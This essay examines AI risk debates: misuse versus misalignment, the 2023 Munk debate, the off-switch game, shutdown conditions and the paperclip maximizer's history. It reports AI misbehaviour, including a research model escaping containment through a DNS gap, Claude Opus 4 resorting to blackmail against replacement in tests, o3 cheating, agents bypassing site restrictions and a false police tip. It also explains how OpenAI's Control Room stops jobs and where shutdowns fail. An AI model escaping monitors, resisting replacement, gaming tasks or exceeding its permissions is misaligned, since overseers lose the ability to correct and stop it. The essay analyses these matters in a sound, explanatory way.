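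Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to criticise the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They added a third category, *structural risk*, which comes from the pressures and incentives around a technology. Some historians think Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create a similar pressure by making it easier to track another country's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons might then strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

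"Accident" in this scheme is broader than "misalignment". It covers any unintended behaviour, including a car mistaking what is in front of it. Negligence is harder to place. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the author to mean that much, perhaps most, of the risk comes from negligent but unintended harm. Another, Rohin Shah, answered that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests nobody in particular did wrong. The Uber crash seems to be both an accident and a product of structural pressure.

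The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society, so "systemic" refers to how far a harm spreads, while "structural" refers to its cause. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but wasn't a systemic harm.

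### The Munk debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, four scientists met in Toronto to debate the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who had debated Stuart Russell in the same series in 2021, argued against it.

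Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with support for the motion falling from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. But von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end and that people voted by email instead. Nobody has said how many did, so the change may mean nothing. The motion also covered every kind of AI risk, so the vote can't show whether supporters feared terrorists, rogue machines or both.

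Tegmark had separated the risks clearly in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian outlet, recorded before the debate. He described three ways in which AI could wipe people out:

- An AI relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human goals.
- A person tells a completely obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. In that case, Tegmark said, "it's the human being unaligned".
- Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete the ones that don't, until people have lost control.

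Mitchell told The Hub that the only plausible scenario was a bad actor using AI, though she doubted that AI would give anyone a powerful enough new way to destroy humanity. Bengio combined misuse and misalignment, warning of powerful entities that people could misuse or lose control of, and of users who would give them dangerous instructions "intentionally or not".

The two risks were harder to keep apart on stage, judging by Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary that often leaves out who is speaking. In his rebuttal, Tegmark asked LeCun how he would stop someone from giving an obedient AI a goal like world domination. The next speaker, evidently LeCun, compared AI to turbojets and said that engineers would start with a system about as clever as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and only then build a cleverer one. That reply addresses misalignment,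 but Tegmark had asked about misuse, and people can still use a reliable system to do harm.

The proponents made the opposite switch. When someone asked why an AI would want to harm humans, one of them, apparently Tegmark, first talked about malicious use, which explains only why a person would want to. He then made the relevant point, that a goal people give an AI can have harmful consequences they never intended.

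### Good people's AI against bad people's AI

LeCun did have an answer to misuse. He told The Hub that if bad actors had powerful AI, good people would have more powerful AI, because they outnumber the bad actors and have more money. He pointed out that social media companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda. He made the same argument on stage, where he accepted that attackers sometimes have the advantage but saw no reason they always would. His argument would fail against any weapon that is much easier to use than to stop.

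The argument that good people's AI will outnumber bad people's AI doesn't answer concerns about misalignment, because it assumes that the good people's AI does what they want. Suppose there are 100 powerful AI systems, and well-meaning people own 95 of them. If every system obeys its owner, the defenders outnumber the attackers by 19 to 1. But if the standard training method gives all 100 systems a goal that nobody intended, the good people may have no reliable defenders.

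LeCun replied to concerns about misalignment by saying that people wouldn't build unsafe AI. He told The Hub that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions", and that developers who couldn't make AI safe would stop. In his argument, engineers first make AI obedient, and the obedient AI then protects people from those with bad intentions. The argument is consistent, but its second step depends on the first, and a listener who remembers only the second may think it addresses both risks.

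If a proponent warned about misalignment, LeCun replied that good people's AI would win, and the proponent answered that attackers have the advantage, both would be making the same error of assuming that AI obeys its owner. That doesn't seem to have happened in Toronto, where the argument about good and bad actors was mostly a reply to worries about misuse.

In her opening statement, Mitchell also argued that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, so its use of AI wouldn't make AI research itself an existential threat. Tegmark evidently thought that misuse counted towards the motion. Here they disagreed about what the motion meant, so evidence about terrorists couldn't have settled the matter.

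### Byrnes's five ways of talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote an analysis of the debate that lists five confusions:

1. LeCun saw no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk *so that* they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city, which look like a minor problem to outsiders because the fire department takes them seriously.
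2. Everyone kept turning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned no date and no type of AI.
3. Both sides chose arguments partly for the good or bad feelings they would create about AI.
4. The speakers slid from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
5. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation. Byrnes objected that this assumes the motion is false, because a real and substantial risk of extinction would deserve attention too.

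None of these is the confusion between misuse and misalignment, though the fourth comes closest because the two risks often call for different policies. Byrnes discussed the problem with LeCun's argument separately from the list. He wrote that good people can't use good AI to stop bad AI if nobody knows how to build a good one. He traced this to a technical disagreement, which is probably the main one between them. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to make a human-level AI obedient, and Byrnes thought the method would fail.

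The list also leaves out a confusion about the size of the risk. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying that his side argued only that "the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". These claims can both be true. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and von Wendt recalls that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, which is negligible but not zero. The post suggests better motions, such as one on slowing down AI research or on publishing the most advanced models. A motion like that would have made the speakers say what practical difference their views made, but it would also have made Byrnes's fourth confusion the topic of the debate.

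### Reasons to combine the risks and reasons to separate them

There is a good case for treating misuse and misalignment together. Both depend on many of the same abilities. For example, an AI that could design a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist, and it would also be dangerous if its own goals were wrong. Some safeguards also work against both. A company that protects its models from theft keeps them away from criminals, and may also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Early detection of a new disease helps whether a person or an AI released it. Some cases, like the saboteur's, involve both risks.

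Anyone deciding how much to worry about AI should also count both misuse and misalignment. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% from misuse and 5% from misalignment, and the two are independent, the combined chance is about 7.9%. A critic who proved that misuse could never cause such a catastrophe would lower the total only to 5%. Counting both favoured Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto, because they needed just one of the risks to be real. But a proponent who brings up misuse whenever somebody challenges the case for misalignment, and then goes back to misalignment, is doing what Yudkowsky objected to in *Logical Rudeness*.

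It makes sense to keep the risks apart mainly because they need different remedies. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who worry about misuse look for lessons in fields like biotechnology, and consider reviewing research before publication or keeping powerful systems away from people who would abuse them. Those who worry about accidents turn to engineers, who try to make AI systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new situations. Structural risks call for historians and social scientists, and often for agreements between countries, because one company or government can't remove the pressure alone.

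A remedy for one risk can make the other worse. An AI that always obeyed its owner would be a great advance on misalignment, but it would also obey an owner who wanted to commit mass murder. LeCun argued on stage for open-source AI, which he compared to Wikipedia. Publishing a model lets independent researchers look for hidden goals, but it also lets criminals try to remove its safeguards. Whether openness is good or bad for "AI risk" therefore depends on which risk is meant.

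### Evidence about one risk and not the other

The risks also need different evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that bears on misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off.

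Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed significance. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

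The trial is a fairly direct test of Mitchell's claim that terrorists can already find what they need online, because the comparison group had internet access. The result gives her claim some support. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models participants used are now more than a year out of date.

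The trial's results aren't evidence about misalignment, because it didn't test what goals the models had. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, but those were mistakes. If everyone in the AI group had succeeded, the result would have been alarming evidence about misuse, but it still wouldn't have shown whether an AI would pursue a goal of its own. At most, it would have suggested that a misaligned AI could get untrained people to do its laboratory work.

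The cheating that METR found in OpenAI's o3 is evidence about misalignment only, because nobody was trying to misuse the model. It doesn't show whether o3 could help a novice make a virus. o3 was also one of the models in the biology trial, but the novices' poor results there don't make its cheating any less of a concern.

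## Can a dangerous AI simply be unplugged?

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed switching off intelligent machines before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, he warned that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought humanity should feel greatly humbled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk at the start of its study of when a machine would leave its off switch alone. Turing went on to say that the danger could "give us anxiety", so he didn't mean the switch as a reassurance. His phrase "at strategic moments" also implies that somebody has to know when those moments are, a condition that later versions of the idea usually leave out.

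People have since argued about whether a machine would *want* to stay on and whether it *could*. Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would want to, because staying on helps with almost any goal. In September 2015 Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, told Tech Insider that he saw no reason for an AI to resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Stuart Russell replied in 2016 that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He expanded the line into an example about a coffee-fetching robot in his 2019 debate with LeCun.

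The argument about whether people could unplug a dangerous AI is simpler, and it is the one most people hear. LeCun said in 2019 that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. The exchange about unplugging and copying appeared in The Spectator and, in 2025, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. In 2026, Kim Komando told her readers that unplugging AI "isn't a plan".

### What a shutdown requires

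"Pull the plug" and "it will have copied itself" both make the question one of physical access. In practice, a shutdown depends on a chain of conditions:

1. Someone notices that the system is doing something wrong.
2. They judge it serious, and don't dismiss it as another false alarm.
3. They have the authority to stop the system, or can quickly reach someone who does.
4. Whoever decides accepts the cost of stopping.
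5. The stop works, on every copy.

Plugs and copies affect only the last of the five conditions. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, the shutdown succeeds about 77% of the time, and a perfect plug would raise that to 81%. If the chance of noticing the fault is only 50% and the others stay at 95%, the shutdown succeeds about 41% of the time, and a perfect plug would raise that to 43%. These figures are rough because the conditions aren't really independent and people often get a second chance to notice a fault.

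OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that definition, a company that couldn't accept the consequences of stopping its model would arguably have lost control of it, even if the model were running in the company's own building.

### The best case on each side

The critics' best argument starts with an advanced AI's dependence on hardware and people. Serving a leading model to the public takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and people have to maintain the chips, the cooling and the power supply. A single escaped copy would need far less, but it would still need expensive hardware whose owner might notice. Operators also often stop jobs, restart machines and withdraw software, usually for routine reasons. They can stop an AI because it behaves oddly, without having to prove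 that it is plotting.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused access to the model because it had failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and restored limited access. Critics expect this sort of trial and error to keep AI safe.

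Proponents answer with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a capable system behaves well until it is hard to stop. People would notice nothing wrong at first. The longer the system behaved well, the more work they would hand over to it and the more a shutdown would disrupt, so the system could become hard to stop without copying itself anywhere.

The way companies introduce new models gives this argument some support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models in isolation because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start to use a model for real work, it gets access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code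 and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Just as the model becomes more useful, the company starts to rely less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own alignment.

The two sides disagree about whether people will notice that a system is dangerous while they can still easily stop it. The failures companies found in 2026 favour the critics so far, because the agents misbehaved long before they could have overpowered anyone. Proponents can reply that people only know about the failures somebody caught. That is true, but if it were their whole case, no record of early detection could ever count against it.

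### The off-switch game

Critics would have a much stronger argument if engineers could build a machine with an incentive to keep its off switch working. In 2015, MIRI researchers tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept a shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, the best the MIRI researchers could do was make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell's group instead imagined a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is.

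The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or it can turn itself off. It can also defer to the human by telling her about the action and waiting for her to either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. Deferring is better because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good.

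A human who errs 30% of the time will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring to her is still the robot's best choice, with a value of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. If she erred half the time, deferring would be worth −1. The robot would then learn no more from her decision than from a random power cut, and it would do better to turn itself off.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

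| What the robot believes about the action | Acts at once | Turns itself off | Defers to a human who is always right | Defers to a human who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

In the middle row, the robot would defer to a perfect judge but would bypass the switch if the human erred 30% of the time, because the expected value of bypassing it is 7 and that of deferring is 5.7. A robot certain of +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and loses 3 on average by deferring to a human who errs 30% of the time.

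Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. They proved that if she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If she makes mistakes, Δ depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs.

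A well-designed robot may sometimes ignore its off switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. A robot that is too unsure of what people want also can't choose useful actions to propose, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

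Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot would do for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the game to players who can't observe everything. In that version, a human who reasons perfectly may still press the switch at the wrong time if the robot knows something she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another gap in their own game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

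The game shows that LeCun was right to doubt that every intelligent machine must resist being stopped. But it assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is best for the human, and nobody has a reliable way to train a system to have that goal. If a model has learned to pursue a high score, as OpenAI's o3 sometimes seemed to, being stopped would lower its score without giving it any information about its goal.

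### Tests of shutdown in language models

In 2025 researchers tested whether language models would let people shut them down in the middle of a task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in some runs. Some people saw this as an early form of self-preservation. Others thought the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and had put the task first. If so, clearer instructions should remove most of the resistance.

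The disagreement matters for predicting what later models will do, but less for safety than it may seem. Russell's coffee robot has no wish to survive either, and it still disables the person who might stop it. Testing whether a model keeps interfering when it has clear instructions to stop and good reason to think the situation is real would be more useful.

These tests differ from Anthropic's blackmail experiments of the same year, which tested whether a model would scheme against a planned shutdown rather than whether it would obey an order to stop. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios in a simulated company, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according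 to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has eliminated the behaviour from newer models. If its explanation is right, LeCun's 2015 claim was too strong, because Claude picked up something like a survival instinct without anyone programming it in.

### Halts and delays in 2026

By 2026 companies were stopping advanced AI systems for safety reasons, which provides some evidence of which steps in a shutdown can fail. On 20 September an OpenAI research model was working on a search task in an environment without internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes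 and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Fortune (2026) had described OpenAI's new rules in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Monitoring tools had to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff had to pause the run immediately if they couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September the alert came in half the permitted time, but staff took much longer to stop the run than the rules allowed. The model was running on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so the fifth condition failed for reasons unrelated to copying.

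OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot reports that the company also decided to abandon the run and start a new one. On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

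These decisions are good evidence for the critics on the fourth condition, since a company in a fierce commercial race accepted a real setback. But the setback was fairly limited. Pausing research for 11 days is much easier than switching off a system that hospitals or banks use every day.

In November OpenAI announced a new way to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Each time a job needs more output from a model, OpenAI's computers check whether the job still has permission to run. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the computers refuse its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to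 eliminate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests for output until it is working again.

This design partly answers the worry that an AI would disable its own off switch, because an AI that simply knocked out Control Room would stop itself. It wouldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers, so the usual reply about copying is valid in that case. It also covers only research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to the public.

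The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop the job, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little harm. Anthropic could have stopped Claude at any moment, but Claude had presumably finished the task long before anyone noticed the problem.

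There were other lapses. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter to Anthropic about three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

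None of these agents is known to have hidden from its developers over the long term, as a system planning a treacherous turn would. Critics assume that people will notice trouble promptly, and the delays count against that assumption even without any cunning by the AI, but they don't show that the proponents' scenario is likely. Companies can also shorten such delays by reviewing records sooner, and OpenAI's 15-minute alert suggests they can shorten them a great deal.

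Detection may also get harder because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out, and research by Anthropic and others, cited by Fortune, has shown that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

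Some of the new rules make a shutdown depend less on anyone's judgement or courage. Under the August procedure, staff have to pause a run unless they can show that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and proposes that companies be required to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Under rules like these, a run stops if nobody can justify continuing it. That is a sensible default for research, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI running a power grid, where stopping the system could itself be an emergency.

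## How both sides come to share an error

People who argue over whether they could unplug a dangerous AI often assume, without noticing, that it is harmless while the plug is within reach. This shared mistake is odd because each side has good reason to look for faults in what the other says. Five mechanisms could explain it. They may well operate one after another, and each leads to a prediction about the six disputes.

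### From an example to a shared mistake

The shared error may start when a writer invents a vivid story to explain one point and people who retell it leave out the writer's qualifications. If so, later versions should keep the story's images, such as the broom or the paperclip, but change its lesson.

Like most people, critics then encounter the popular version first, and they respond to that version. Critics who start from the technical texts will probably raise different objections.

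A proponent who replies to an objection may accept whatever the objection took for granted. The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying habit in a 1979 paper, *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. According to his *rule of accommodation*, when a remark makes sense only if something is taken for granted, listeners usually start taking it for granted unless somebody objects. Suppose a colleague arrives late and explains that she had to take her dog to the vet. Listeners who didn't know she had a dog will usually accept that she does, though she only implied it, and ask whether it is all right.

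This habit saves a lot of time, but people follow it just as readily when the assumption is false. A proponent who answers "Why not just unplug it?" by saying that the AI will have copied itself has accepted the critic's test for danger, much as the colleagues accepted the dog. If accommodation causes the shared errors, they should appear mainly in replies and seldom in what proponents write unprompted.

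Yudkowsky (2004) described a slower form of this in himself. In a December email to a mailing list, he wrote that the more he had to argue about a question, the more his attention shifted to it, "even if it's the wrong question". When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and he suspected that years of arguing against it had helped lead him to the later, mistaken belief that superintelligent machines would inevitably be benevolent. This is one man's memory of his own reasoning, and he overcorrected instead of agreeing with his opponents, but it suggests that arguing over a bad question can affect what people believe long after the argument ends.

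A word with two meanings can hide a mistake from both sides, because each side hears the meaning it expects. In that case, replacing the word with its two definitions should shrink the dispute or move it to another question.

Finally, a time limit favours the shortest answer. When a critic says we could just unplug the AI, a proponent can reply "It will have copied itself" much faster than they can explain why the plug was never the main problem. The same speakers will therefore probably accept false assumptions more often on stage than in writing.

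### How the paperclip maximizer got its factory

The best-documented example of this process is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The earliest known mention is in an email Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the hostile AIs he worried about would have no admirable qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because of their own moral make-up, but he didn't explain how an AI would come to have it.

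Bostrom used the example in a paper he presented at a conference in Germany that summer. His superintelligence has a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resists any attempt to change that goal. He wrote that this could happen if, for example, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine then turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. The story had factories from the start, but the AI built them rather than working in one, and nobody had asked it for paperclips.

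It is unclear whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky borrowed the example from the other. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and the two knew each other's work. Yudkowsky believes he sent an earlier, fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

The example soon became shorthand. In February 2004 Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips" in passing while discussing whether a mind could hold together if its parts were very far apart. In his December email, he interrupted his correspondent's point about what AI was likely to do for investors with "Turn the solar system into paperclips." Anyone who wondered where a machine would get such a goal had to guess, and the obvious guess was that somebody wanted paperclips.

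In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, designers build an AI to manage production in a factory and give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Arbital, a website of explanations that Yudkowsky helped to found, blamed the popular press for turning the paperclip example into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Some journalists may have done so, but they could have found the factory in Bostrom's book, the best-known one on the proponents' side.

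In many later versions, the goal became an order. In *Human extinction from alignment problems*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, David Wheeler (2023) described an AI "told to make as many paperclips as it can". He considered extinction a legitimate long-term concern because computers do what people tell them, not what people meant. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun calls the example a thought experiment about poorly specified AI and asks readers to imagine giving a machine this one objective. In February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* described a computer programmed to produce as many paper clips as possible.

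Critics adopted the same version. Pinker objects that nobody would build a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. That is a good answer to Bostrom's factory, but it doesn't address a goal that nobody chose. Not every sceptical account includes the careless owner, however. In Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, an article about technologists who doubt that AI will run out of control, the AI simply "decides" to amass paperclips.

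In an exchange over the factory, both sides share an error if the critic argues that no sensible person would give such an order and the proponent answers that no order could be careful enough. *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* comes close to the proponent's answer. Its author knows that a distorted version is circulating and that Yudkowsky regretted his original wording. The post also discusses models that deceived researchers to keep their values, which is a point about training. But it ends by warning that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips without causing a massacre, however precise the wording.

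Yudkowsky has since given a very different account of where the paperclips come from. A company trains a research AI, perhaps only to obey orders safely, and seems to succeed. Its programmers keep fixing the bad behaviour they find, but the faults they can't see remain. The system learns what its trainers want to hear, and its real goal comes from some accident of training that nobody understands. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal, per gram of matter, might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip. In this story nobody mentions paperclips to the AI. Yudkowsky called the factory version "a silly idea" and a distortion.

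Bostrom's programmers choose the wrong goal, which is a failure of outer alignment. The company in Yudkowsky's account fails at *inner alignment*, which means getting the trained system to adopt the goal its trainers chose.

### The attempt to rename it

Yudkowsky complained about the misunderstanding on Twitter in October 2022. By the following April, LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, had renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, with a historical note that many people had taken the lesson to be about outer alignment. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's entry of the same name lists Raymond Arnold, Ryan Greenblatt and several others, so Yudkowsky apparently inspired the change but did not make it himself.

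The account of the example's origin changed along with its name. Successive versions of Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* credit the first description to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky alone. One version presented it as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment. A later editor attributed the claim to Yudkowsky, as something he "has since stated".

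That editor was right to be careful. Yudkowsky may well have had inner alignment in mind, but his March 2003 email doesn't show it. Bostrom's paper describes a mistake by the designers, so readers who drew the outer-alignment lesson from it understood him correctly.

The new name hasn't replaced the old one. The AI in the renamed entry still spends most of its time producing paperclips, and Yudkowsky's own entry, last updated in October 2025, is still titled *Paperclip maximizer*. Some readers objected to the change, arguing that squiggles and paperclips now stand for different ideas despite their common origin.

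For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether an owner ordered the paperclips or training produced the goal by accident. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, uses the example to illustrate a stable goal, instrumental convergence and indifference to people, and all three follow equally well in either case. The factory version, where an owner orders the paperclips, misleads people only when they use it to explain how an AI would acquire a bad goal or how developers could prevent that.

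### Spinach and its debunkers

A correction can also spread without anybody checking it, as a story about spinach shows. Many people have heard that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. In the usual version, scientists in the 1890s recorded ten times too much iron, and German chemists found the mistake in the 1930s, too late to change the public's mind. The cancer researcher Terence Hamblin told this story in a 1981 British Medical Journal article about fraudulent science and gave no reference for it.

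The criminologist Mike Sutton wanted to cite the story of the spinach decimal error in an article about how bad data affects policy, so he looked for the original papers. In *Spinach Iron and Popeye* (2010), he reported that he couldn't find a decimal error or the chemists who were supposed to have discovered it. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's *Academic Urban Legends* (2014) showed that researchers had passed the story from article to article as a lesson in careful scholarship. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, concluded that people who use the story to debunk the spinach myth are creating "a new shared delusion".

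Sutton's own account also had to be corrected. He first suspected that Hamblin had invented the decimal error, then found that the nutritionist Arnold Bender had told the story in the 1970s. In *Spinach in Blunderland* (2016), Mielewczik and Moll searched German and French sources that Sutton had missed and traced the belief that spinach is rich in iron back to the 1850s. They also found a likely reason for the story about the decimal point. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so iron makes up roughly ten times as large a share of the dried leaf. A 1912 textbook put one chemist's figure for fresh spinach, 0.0045%, next to another's for dried spinach, 0.045%, and a hasty reader would have taken the difference for a misplaced decimal point.

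Mielewczik and Moll think the most likely source of the legend is a 1934 German textbook table that showed a similar tenfold gap. *The wrong old narrative* offers another explanation, that Bender may have misremembered a decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article about peas and beans as one about spinach. Neither explanation is proven.

The spinach story isn't fully a shared error, because the debunkers rejected the claim about iron and didn't build their reply on it. But like the believers, they were willing to accept a good story without looking for its source. Unsourced claims can spread widely. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth's surface lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it. They found the figure in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. Other works had cited those articles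 4,125 times in total. Some writers had altered the number or its context.

### What makes a distortion easy to accept

These histories show how a distorted claim spreads, but not why listeners fail to challenge it. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), by the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, distinguishes a straw man, which is an invented position, from a weak man, which is a poor version of the argument that somebody holds. A listener can often expose a straw man by asking who holds it. That question doesn't expose a weak man, because somebody does hold it, and only a listener who knows the better versions will notice that they are missing.

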